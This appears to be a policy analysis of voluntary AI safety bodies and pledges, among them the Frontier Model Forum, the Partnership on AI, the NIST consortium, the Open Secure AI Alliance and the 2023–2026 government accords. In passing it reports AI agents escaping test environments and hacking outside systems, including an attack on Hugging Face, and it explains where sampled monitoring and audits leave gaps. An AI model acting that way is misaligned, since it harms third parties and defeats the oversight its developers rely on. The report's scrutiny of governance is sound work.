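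By December 2025 the Forum had six directors, one from each member company. They included Anthropic's head of global affairs, OpenAI's head of national security policy and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. People in such jobs can probably persuade their companies to send experts to a working group or approve an exchange of information, which helps a body that relies on cooperation.

The Forum's board would be badly placed to discipline a member company. If the Forum suspected that a company had neglected its safety reviews, the decision would presumably fall to one of that company's own employees and five employees of its rivals. The rivals might be lenient because they could later face the same kind of case. If they were strict, the company could accuse them of using the Forum to hold back a competitor. The executive director works under the board and would have little protection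 if he pursued a case that its members did not want to hear.

The Forum took in $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If members pay equal shares, each has paid about $500,000 a year, first with four members and then with six. The fee is negligible for companies this large, but the Forum would lose a sixth of its income if one of them left, so a resignation would hurt the Forum more than the member.

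The founders planned to give outsiders a role. The Forum's *Our purpose*, published around the launch, said the Forum would set up an advisory board within months, with people from a variety of backgrounds. A 2024 version of the *Our mission* page still said that a global advisory board, with members from academia and civil society, would inform the Forum's work. By September 2026 the page no longer included that sentence, and the 2025 annual report lists directors but no advisers. Such a board might not have had any power over the companies, but its members could have resigned publicly if the companies ignored them.

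Outside researchers receive money through the Forum from the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research grant programme that the founding companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant went to SecureBio, now one of Anthropic's outside evaluators, for a test of how well models can help with practical problems in virology. The test has 322 questions, many built around original photographs and micrographs, and both labs and regulators can use it.

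An outside body, the Meridian Institute, originally managed the fund, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. An association that the labs control therefore now awards grants to people who develop tests for the labs' models. The grants have paid for useful work, and there is no public evidence that the Forum has favoured friendly researchers. Still, a researcher who hopes for another grant has some reason to avoid embarrassing the labs.

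The policy against lobbying matters because critics worried from the start that the Forum would help the industry write its own rules. Fortune (2023) quoted an expert who thought policymakers, rather than the Forum, were responsible for guarding against undue influence. The Forum still advises governments. In his testimony, Meserole said he would refrain from advocating specific measures, but he also urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information, one of which the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones. His advice may be right, since people share secrets more readily with those they already trust, but it also favours an arrangement that the companies control.

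### What members tell one another

In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement to share information about frontier models. Labs have an obvious interest in doing this for some kinds of information. A jailbreak, which is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, will sometimes work on several companies' models, so a lab that hears about one early can fix its own model before anyone uses it. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out what the agreement covers:

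- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws that could weaken a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from.
- **Threats:** attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who might be behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

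A lab reveals little to competitors by reporting a jailbreak, especially one it has already fixed. It would probably be more reluctant to report a capability of concern, because the report could reveal what its next model can do.

The agreement tries to address this by restricting how recipients may use the information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents, and all nine must serve safety or security. A company that learned about a rival's new capability could use the warning to design a safety test but not to plan a competing product. Violations would be hard to prove, since the same engineers may work on both. Competition law also limits what rivals may tell one another, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance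 on it.

Sharing is voluntary. Meserole calls the arrangement a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from the ordinary terms of membership. The Forum has not published the agreement, and its descriptions do not mention any duty to pass on a particular warning or any deadline for doing so. A lab whose own agents attacked another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could apparently choose whether to tell the other members. It is unclear whether members could cut off a free rider that received their warnings and shared none of its own.

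In February 2026, the Forum reported on the agreement's first year in *Progress Update*. Members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which the Forum said had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. In May, it said the exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

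These claims are plausible but impossible to check. The Forum did not say how many warnings there had been or how many members had contributed, and it described no case in which a warning from one lab had led another to fix something. It has good reason to keep the details of a working jailbreak secret, but a count of warnings, or the typical time between a warning and a fix, would be much less useful to an attacker and would help outsiders judge whether the system works.

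Some of the Forum's related work is public. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a preliminary method for comparing the risks of jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. A shared scale could help a lab decide which warnings from rival labs to address first.

For now, only members receive the information. *FMF Information Sharing* describes a broader founding mandate, under which the mechanism would also connect industry with government and civil society. In 2026 the Forum said it would try sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, and explore what it could appropriately share with governments. Many labs already have their own voluntary channels to the US government, according to Meserole, so officials may hear about some of the same problems. But each company decides what to tell them.

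The Forum distinguishes sharing of this kind from incident reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after a specified event, usually because the law requires it. It argues that companies will share less if taking part in a forum exposes them to reporting duties. This is a reasonable concern, particularly for near misses and early signs of trouble that a company might otherwise keep to itself. But separating the two also makes the Forum's channel a poor way to hold members to account, because the warnings go to competitors, who can improve their own defences but cannot make the company that sent the warning change its behaviour.

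### The campaign against model copying

The channel's most publicized use is partly commercial. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". The technique is common and often legitimate, but the labs object when someone uses it to copy their models in breach of their terms of service.

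The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. OpenAI also pointed to a memo in which it had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American labs. One of Bloomberg's sources said US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs those labs billions of dollars a year in profit.

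Safety is one argument for cooperating on this. Meserole told Congress that a copy can have the original model's capabilities without its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if the copier releases it openly. An early warning from one lab about a network of suspicious accounts could help the others block the same people.

But the companies would want to stop the copying even if it posed no danger to the public, because cheap imitations take their customers. Their cooperation shows that rivals will exchange sensitive information when they face a common competitor, but it is weak evidence that the Forum could get members to do something that costs them money, such as holding back a profitable model.

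### Breaking the rules and leaving

The Forum has not published any rule on auditing its members, punishing them, expelling them or accepting their resignations. Its *Publications* list had 18 issue briefs and five technical reports by September 2026, and none of their titles refers to these subjects. One report covers third-party assessments, but as a practice for labs to adopt. The Forum is a Delaware corporation and presumably has bylaws that say how a membership ends. If they include a power of expulsion, there is no public record that the Forum has used it.

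The commitment to three years of funding is the only published duty with a fixed minimum term. If it is part of a signed contract, the Forum could perhaps claim the unpaid fees from a member that left early. The cost would be trivial for these companies, and they would incur it for leaving the Forum, not for unsafe conduct. For Amazon and Meta, three years from joining would end in May 2027. If the same term applied to the founders from the launch, it ended in July 2026.

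A member that left would lose access to the other companies' warnings, which may well be worth more to it than the fee. It might also face awkward questions from customers and governments. These are reasons to stay, but they give a member little reason to behave better, since a company that cuts its safety tests short can keep receiving warnings as long as the other five tolerate it. Three of the founders are also planning the separate Standards Authority, which The Information reports they hope to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

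## Consortia open to many members

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. Three larger bodies are open to the many other organisations that study these models, build on them or suffer when they go wrong: the Partnership on AI; a consortium run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); and the Open Secure AI Alliance. Nvidia and other companies launched the alliance in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

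| | Partnership on AI | NIST AI Consortium | Open Secure AI Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Companies, nonprofits and research bodies | Organisations with relevant technical ability, American or foreign | Companies, researchers and government bodies |
| Size | More than 100 members in October 2020 | More than 280 organisations at the start | 37 founders, and more than 120 members eight days later |
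| What members owe | An effort to uphold eight tenets, and a fee from companies | Whatever their research agreement with NIST requires | No published duty, though the Alliance invites contributions |
| Can the body change a member's conduct? | By persuasion | By contract, on matters such as staffing and publicity | By persuasion |

### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to work out good practice for AI. By October 2018 it had more than 70 members, according to Silicon Republic's *Baidu becomes first Chinese company to join US-led AI ethics group* (2018). Two years later it had more than 100, and over half were nonprofit, civic or human rights groups, as VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reported. Three of these groups, the American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier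 Foundation, led or supported efforts to ban facial recognition, while their fellow members Amazon and Microsoft sold facial recognition software.

Members of the Partnership on AI made no legally binding promise when they joined. The Verge's *Partnership on AI PAI welcomes first China Baidu member* (2018) reported that they had to "believe in and endeavor to uphold" its eight tenets. Nobody can check whether a company believes a tenet, and a company that tried to uphold one but failed would still have met the second requirement. Companies also paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership, according to a Wired figure cited in *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI*.

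The Partnership took positions on some contested subjects. For example, it opposed using algorithms to assess the risk posed by defendants awaiting trial. But it rarely revealed which members had contributed to a policy paper, so outsiders had trouble telling which companies agreed with a recommendation and could hardly accuse one of breaking a commitment.

### Why Access Now and Baidu left

Access Now, an international digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI in about 2019. In *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*, it said it hoped to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" and argued that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards. This was a lot to expect of the Partnership, since its members had made no binding promises.

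Access Now resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020. It wrote that civil society had a shrinking role in the Partnership, and that it had not seen the Partnership change companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, and thought the Partnership would never support one because its members' views differed so radically.

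Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, told VentureBeat that changing an industry takes time and that the organisation had been running programmes for only two years. She said companies were already making somewhat different choices because of their membership, and gave the example of Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a challenge to detect deepfakes. She also cited the Partnership's work on fairness and transparency, but would not name the companies it had influenced. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful, and had chosen to inform the debate without taking a side.

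Her examples are weak. Entering a deepfake challenge costs a large company very little, and nobody outside can check a claim about companies she would not name. Amazon and Microsoft had made a more expensive change in June 2020, when both temporarily stopped selling facial recognition to the police. But they did so during enormous street protests, and Lyons did not claim credit for their decisions.

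Access Now's departure seems to have changed little inside the Partnership. Lyons defended the Partnership's neutrality on facial recognition, and dozens of other civic groups stayed. The departure's main effect was to give outsiders a frank account of how little influence one member thought it had.

Baidu was harder to replace. The search company joined in October 2018 as the first member from mainland China, although Hong Kong University's engineering school already belonged. Lyons said at the time that the Partnership could not achieve its aims without the world's leading AI companies, including Chinese ones. When Baidu left in 2020, she said it had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return the following year, according to Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020).

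Experts suspected that tension between the United States and China mattered more than the fee in Baidu's decision to leave. Baidu's revenue in 2019 was $15.4 billion, so a fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of it. Companies do cut small expenses in bad years, but it is hard to believe that Baidu could not afford to stay.

Whatever the reason, the Partnership lost its only corporate member from mainland China, which was a serious setback by Lyons' standard. Baidu could keep developing and selling the same products.

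### The NIST consortium

NIST announced its consortium in November 2023 and received more than 600 letters of interest by mid-January, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). The consortium launched in 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, with more than 280 organisations.

Each member signs a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract under which a federal laboratory and an outside organisation do research together. The laboratory can supply staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay its partner. NIST looks for members that can contribute expertise, products, data or models.

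Under the agreement, a member must name everyone who takes part, including people who help only briefly or informally, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. New colleagues cannot take part until NIST has returned a signed amendment that names them.

It is even stricter about publicity. Under the 2026 version, members may describe their role only in set wording, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product. They may repost NIST's own announcements but must send opinion articles to NIST for clearance. NIST warns that it will "take appropriate action" against members who say more, though it doesn't specify the action.

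This rule makes sense because a lab could otherwise advertise its membership as proof that the government thought its models were safe. The Partnership's members had no such published restriction, and a company could gain some credit from belonging alongside human rights groups whose advice it ignored.

But NIST's description of the agreement mentions no requirement that a lab test a model before release or follow the consortium's guidance. A member could apparently release a dangerous model without breaching the agreement, although a boastful LinkedIn post could breach it.

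CRADAs usually let either side withdraw on written notice, often 30 days, without alleging a breach. A lab that left would probably owe NIST nothing for leaving, but it would lose its place in the consortium's research and its early look at new test methods.

The government can also change the consortium's purpose after members have joined. On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and broadened its work to include innovation, AI adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. An organisation that had joined to work on safety could accept the new aims or, presumably, leave.

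Some of the safety work continues. One of the six task groups is studying how to evaluate AI systems, and NIST is restarting another on chemical and biological security. A third is writing "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI that NIST will pass to private standards bodies. These could become the consortium's most influential product, because buyers and legislators sometimes later make standards compulsory. Helping to write a standard does not oblige a member to follow it in the meantime.

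NIST now accepts letters of interest year-round and screens each applicant. In July 2026 it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August, which suggests the consortium had been fairly quiet before then.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance

The Alliance started on 27 July 2026 with the aim of building and sharing open-source tools to protect software and AI agents. Raj, in *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*, named the founders, who fall roughly into these groups:

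- **AI developers and toolmakers:** Cognition, Hugging Face, LangChain, Nous Research, OpenClaw, Reflection and Thinking Machines.
- **Hardware and chip design:** Cadence, Cisco, Dell Technologies, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NetApp, Nvidia and Synopsys.
- **Business software and data:** Adobe, Cloudera, Databricks, Elastic, IBM, Microsoft, Palantir, Red Hat, Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Snowflake.
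- **Security and network protection:** Cloudflare, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI.
- **Others:** Capital One, DoorDash, the Linux Foundation, NAVER, Siemens, SK Telecom and SpaceX.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were absent from the Open Secure AI Alliance. By 4 August the Alliance had more than 120 members, including BlackRock, Intel and Visa, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Amazon joined that day. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, now runs the Alliance and vets applicants. In October Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said hundreds more companies were waiting to join, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined.

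The reason for their absence is unclear. OpenAI and Google had signed the open letter that led to the Alliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic were among the founders of an earlier open consortium, the Coalition for Secure AI (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and others launch AI cybersecurity consortium*, 2024). They evidently don't object to all such consortia. But the Alliance also campaigns for open models, which users can run and modify on their own machines, and these compete with the closed models that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell.

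Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models because it sells chips to people who run them. Weatherford also said the company wanted to "get ahead of the conversation" in Washington about new AI laws. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, John Strand, who owns a security company, said many new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments stepped in.

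Membership requires very little. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invites members to contribute tools, models or research, work on shared standards and help shape guidance for policymakers. Some members have contributed generously. Uber, for example, released parts of a system it uses to investigate what AI agents have done, which covers more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. When GitLab joined in October, its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) mainly described sharing work it was already doing.

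Free riders matter less here than in a pact to slow down. If a member uses Uber's software and contributes none of its own, Uber still has the software, and one more company can monitor its own agents. This is probably why a body with no published duties has attracted so many useful contributions.

### The SAFE guidelines

Sharing information about one's own failures is harder, and the Alliance has proposed a system for doing so, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat were among the companies that drafted it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft to public comment on 4 August.

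An organisation would report an AI security incident or near miss to SAFE in confidence. SAFE would notify anyone affected, examine what went wrong and look for safeguards that kept failing in different places. It would then publish recommendations, which might include tests or detection rules that other organisations could use directly. Members of the Forum already exchange some warnings, but SAFE would also notify organisations harmed by an incident.

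Members do not have to follow SAFE. In September the Alliance still listed it as a request for comments, so there were no final guidelines. The Linux Foundation says the system is meant for learning, not for blame or enforcement, so even a finished version would probably let each member decide what to report and which recommendations to adopt, unless a law or contract required otherwise.

The proposal cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as an example. That system is also voluntary, but pilots have a strong incentive to use it because the US aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The Alliance has no penalties to waive, and a company that reported an embarrassing failure would help everyone else at some risk that the details would leak or end up in a lawsuit. SAFE may therefore receive mostly reports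 of incidents that would do a company little harm to admit.

### Do more members mean weaker duties?

Critics of large consortia argue that each new member makes a strong rule harder to agree on. Their best example is the Partnership on AI, which tried to reach consensus between companies that sold facial recognition and groups that wanted to ban it, and took no position. Over half its members came from civil society, but they could not impose a binding rule on the companies.

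However, smaller bodies don't necessarily place stronger obligations on their members. The Forum has only six members, and even they have no published duty to share a warning. NIST's consortium has hundreds, and NIST holds every one of them to a signed contract. It can do this because it writes the terms itself and applicants must accept them to join. In principle, it could have made model testing one of the terms for labs, though some might then have refused to join.

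A consortium's ability to impose demanding rules probably depends less on how many members it has than on who writes the rules and whether applicants want to join badly enough to accept them. A consortium that needs its members' agreement will struggle to impose such rules, especially if it also wants to keep growing.

Defenders of wide membership say it brings in the people who bear the risks. The Alliance is some evidence for this view. Hugging Face, the victim of the July attack, helped draft SAFE, and a victim is likely to care whether affected organisations are warned promptly. Banks, telephone companies and software firms that run AI agents can also describe failures that a lab would never see.

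But people who bear the risks need some power as well as membership. Access Now could attend the Partnership's meetings and speak freely, but it could not make companies consult it. SAFE's draft calls for independent governance that represents groups from across the AI industry and its users, which might help if those representatives can demand information. The 37 founders include no consumer, labour or human rights organisation, so many of those at risk are not represented among them.

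Most of the companies that build the most capable models are missing from the Alliance too. Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief of the software company Exabeam, told Infosecurity Magazine that these developers needed to take part and that the industry needed agreed rules on liability when an agent exceeds its instructions. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both the Forum and the Alliance, but the Forum's other four members had not joined the Alliance by October. If one of OpenAI's agents attacked an Alliance member, the victim could describe the damage to SAFE, but the Alliance's rules would not require OpenAI to share its records of what the agent had been trying to do.

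## Pledges that companies sign with governments

OpenAI has stayed out of the Alliance, but in September 2026 it promised the White House that it would have controls to stop its models from hacking other people's systems. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, one of four prominent texts that AI companies have signed with governments since 2023. The others are the commitments to the Biden White House, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of 2024 and the Paris declaration of November 2026. All four are voluntary, and none sets up a body that can punish a signatory.

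| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies: seven in July 2023, eight that September and Apple in July 2024 | 20 companies: 16 in May 2024 and four more in February 2025 | Six companies and President Trump | Nine companies and nine governments, on the list of 10 November |
| Main duties | Test models, share information about risks, protect unreleased models, label AI-made images and audio, publish reports | Set risk thresholds, publish a safety framework, hold back a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings | Disclose risks, support some outside evaluation, be able to shut models down, share warnings |
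| Deadline | None, though companies promised to start at once | Frameworks due by the French summit in February 2025 | None | None |
| Monitoring | Companies' own reports | Companies' own public updates | An auditor and a board committee that each company chooses | Published evaluation findings, but no body that checks on signatories |
| Exit | The pledge lapses once regulation covers substantially the same issues | No exit clause, but companies may change their approach if they publish reasons | No exit clause | No exit clause |

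### The 2023 commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Companies promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to work towards sharing information about risks, to reward outsiders who report flaws, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. The other four commitments were to help users recognise AI-made images and audio, publish reports on new models, study AI's effects on society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

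Where the commitments mentioned particular models, they applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and everything else on the market in July 2023. A company trailing the leaders could therefore keep releasing models that these promises did not cover. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir. By then the White House had changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

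The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force, but nobody is responsible for deciding when that has happened. The European Union and California have since passed laws on some of the same issues, so a company could argue that some of its commitments have already lapsed. The officials who secured the commitments left office in January 2025. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI that month, but nobody formally ended the companies' commitments.

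### How companies scored

To check whether companies had kept these promises, Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who find flaws. They scored all 16 signatories on each, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

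The average company scored 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each commitment varied widely:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
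| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

Companies that make no images or audio passed automatically, which inflated the top score. The eight that do averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, for which the paper gives averages of both 17% and 23% because it is inconsistent about Palantir. The text lists Palantir as one of 11 companies that scored zero, which produces the lower average, but the table of scores gives it full marks, which produces the higher one.

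These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Companies had promised to publish evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and a careful company might keep its security arrangements secret. Some points were also easy to earn. All 16 companies got credit for joining a forum that could share information because they belonged to the NIST consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child sexual exploitation.

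The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. A likely explanation is that large labs with a lot of public attention publish more about safety and also join forums. The Forum's own influence is a less likely explanation because it admits only companies that already publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks. Membership also directly helped companies earn one of the 30 points, but that explains only about three percentage points of the gap.

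The scores also can't measure how much the pledge changed what companies did. OpenAI was red-teaming its models before July 2023 and would probably have continued without the pledge. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making such a pledge, explaining what they did about each commitment and whether they did anything differently because of it. None of the three later texts requires such a report.

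### The Seoul commitments

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. In April 2024, before the Seoul summit, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

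At Seoul, companies made more specific promises, which AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and explain how it planned to keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not do so, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also agreed to publish all of this in a safety framework before the French summit in February 2025.

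The text still leaves much to each company. Companies set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". They must explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to judge their risks, so a company could comply by saying that no outsiders are involved. They may also change their approach, including the promise to stop, as the science develops, provided they publicly give their reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic made a pause depend partly on its lead over competitors. This change therefore may not have breached the Seoul text, although it is hard to reconcile with a promise not to develop a dangerous model at all.

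The deadline at least made one promise easy to check. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 published frameworks. Ten came from the 16 original signatories, though xAI's was still a draft. The eleventh came from Magic, a start-up that builds AI for programming. Seven signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM had only summarized its existing practices.

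Some of the seven had a better excuse than others because they signed later. The UK government added new signatories to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the French summit. MLex (2025) identified them as Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. These companies had only days to meet the deadline, while Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu and the Abu Dhabi institute had almost nine months.

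By December 2025, Nvidia had published a framework, but the later version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the other six as having none. The Seoul text sets no penalty for missing the deadline. Mistral could still sign the Paris declaration in 2025, which credits the Seoul commitments with helping to lay the groundwork for cooperation.

The number of frameworks is also weak evidence that companies follow them. A framework can be short, vague or easy to rewrite. Google DeepMind was already on the third version of its framework by the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the 12 documents.

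### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had published its framework on time, but critics accused it of breaking another part of the Seoul commitments. In March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and called the release experimental. A short report followed about three weeks later. In August, according to Time, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI that accused Google of breaching the commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by outside testers.

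Each side could find some support in what Google had signed. In 2023, Google promised to publish a report for every significant public release covered by the White House commitments, and at Seoul it promised to be open about how it carried out its safety measures. But neither text sets a date for the report on a particular model, and there was no agreed referee to settle the dispute. Google could argue that an experimental release came too early for a full report. Its critics could reply that the public was already using the model, and a warning published weeks later would not help the first users.

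### The accord's four layers

The accord of September 2026 relies on checks inside each company. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its wording. Suppose an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's server. The four layers would work roughly like this:

1. **Internal controls.** The lab monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release. These controls should prevent the break-in or at least detect it.
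2. **An internal checking team.** A separate team finds out whether the monitoring worked and makes sure that somebody fixes any fault.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** An independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working.
4. **An independent board committee.** Directors receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from both groups of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with the problems.

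The fourth layer could help when executives don't want to hear bad news. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A board committee that heard directly from the internal team might have acted on such warnings, if its members were willing to overrule the executives.

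The third layer is weakly worded. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. If a lab chose to review one in every hundred of its agents' actions, and did so, the auditor could truthfully report that the control was working, even though the agents' worst behaviour might be among the unreviewed actions.

The first layer includes the accord's most specific promise, which is about hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments, so the companies knew the problem was real. But they promised to have controls that ensure models do not hack, so a company whose model hacked somebody could say that its controls were robust and had failed only once.

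The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. These meetings could be useful because, as Business Standard points out, the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. For example, the companies could agree on a minimum number of agent actions to review, which would give auditors a firmer standard to check against. However, the accord includes no timetable for the meetings and no way to settle disagreements, and the companies have not promised to publish their decisions.

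The clearest steps since the signing are OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators and METR's work inside Anthropic. The accord probably did little to bring about either, because both companies had promised evaluators closer access more than two weeks before they signed it. It is harder to judge whether all six companies have carried out the four layers, since a company can appoint an auditor and a board committee without announcing either.

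### What "morally binding" means

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The comparison is poor, because a constitution usually comes with courts that interpret it and a procedure for changing it. "Morally binding" is more accurate. The executives gave their word in public, and some may feel bound by it, but a company that broke its word would face no fine or court order under the accord itself.

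A company that breaks its pledge might still face other consequences. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) notes that the Federal Trade Commission has previously treated some broken public promises as unfair or deceptive. The president could also punish a company that had embarrassed him, since the federal government buys AI and controls exports of advanced chips. That possibility might worry a signatory more than any audit would.

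But the president would decide when to use such a threat, and he might not use it to make anyone more careful. On the day he signed the accord, Trump vowed not to "stifle" AI. He seems more likely to resent a company for slowing down than for skipping an audit, and his successor may have no interest in the accord.

Basu reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text suggests that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense, but nobody promised to propose or support such a law.

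### The Paris text

Six weeks later, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, some of whom joined by video. The French presidency published the resulting text as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Dutch government calls it a declaration. It is the only one of the four texts that gives governments, as well as companies, a substantial list of things to do.

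Developers commit to building fail-safe mechanisms that can stop any model operations "within their control", according to the text on Government.nl. The promise also covers models still in training or used only by the company's own staff. This matters because a model can do harm before the company sells it. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

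The promise has three limits. First, a developer must have a way to stop a model but need not use it in any particular situation. At Seoul, companies had at least promised to set thresholds for holding a model back. Second, the words "within their control" exclude copies that other people run. Several signatories, including Mistral and Black Forest Labs, release open models that anyone can download, and they cannot shut down those copies. Third, the text gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples, so a developer might claim that a mechanism that only restricts a model is enough.

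The promise on outside testing has even more qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". There is a reasonable case for some flexibility, because the signatories include Synthesia, which makes AI video software. Testing every video tool as thoroughly as a model that might help to build a biological weapon would be wasteful.

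The second phrase is harder to defend, because a lab that gives evaluators very little access could argue that wider access would be inconsistent with its existing arrangements. For example, OpenAI's agreements with its evaluators are much narrower than Anthropic's agreement with METR, but both companies could say they were keeping this promise.

Another passage has fewer loopholes. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that the responsible national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. The White House accord has no equivalent, since it leaves oversight to the companies. But a company has nothing to comply with where the authorities have set no standards, and it must comply anyway where the standards are law. The promise probably adds most where an authority has recognised a voluntary standard without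 making it compulsory.

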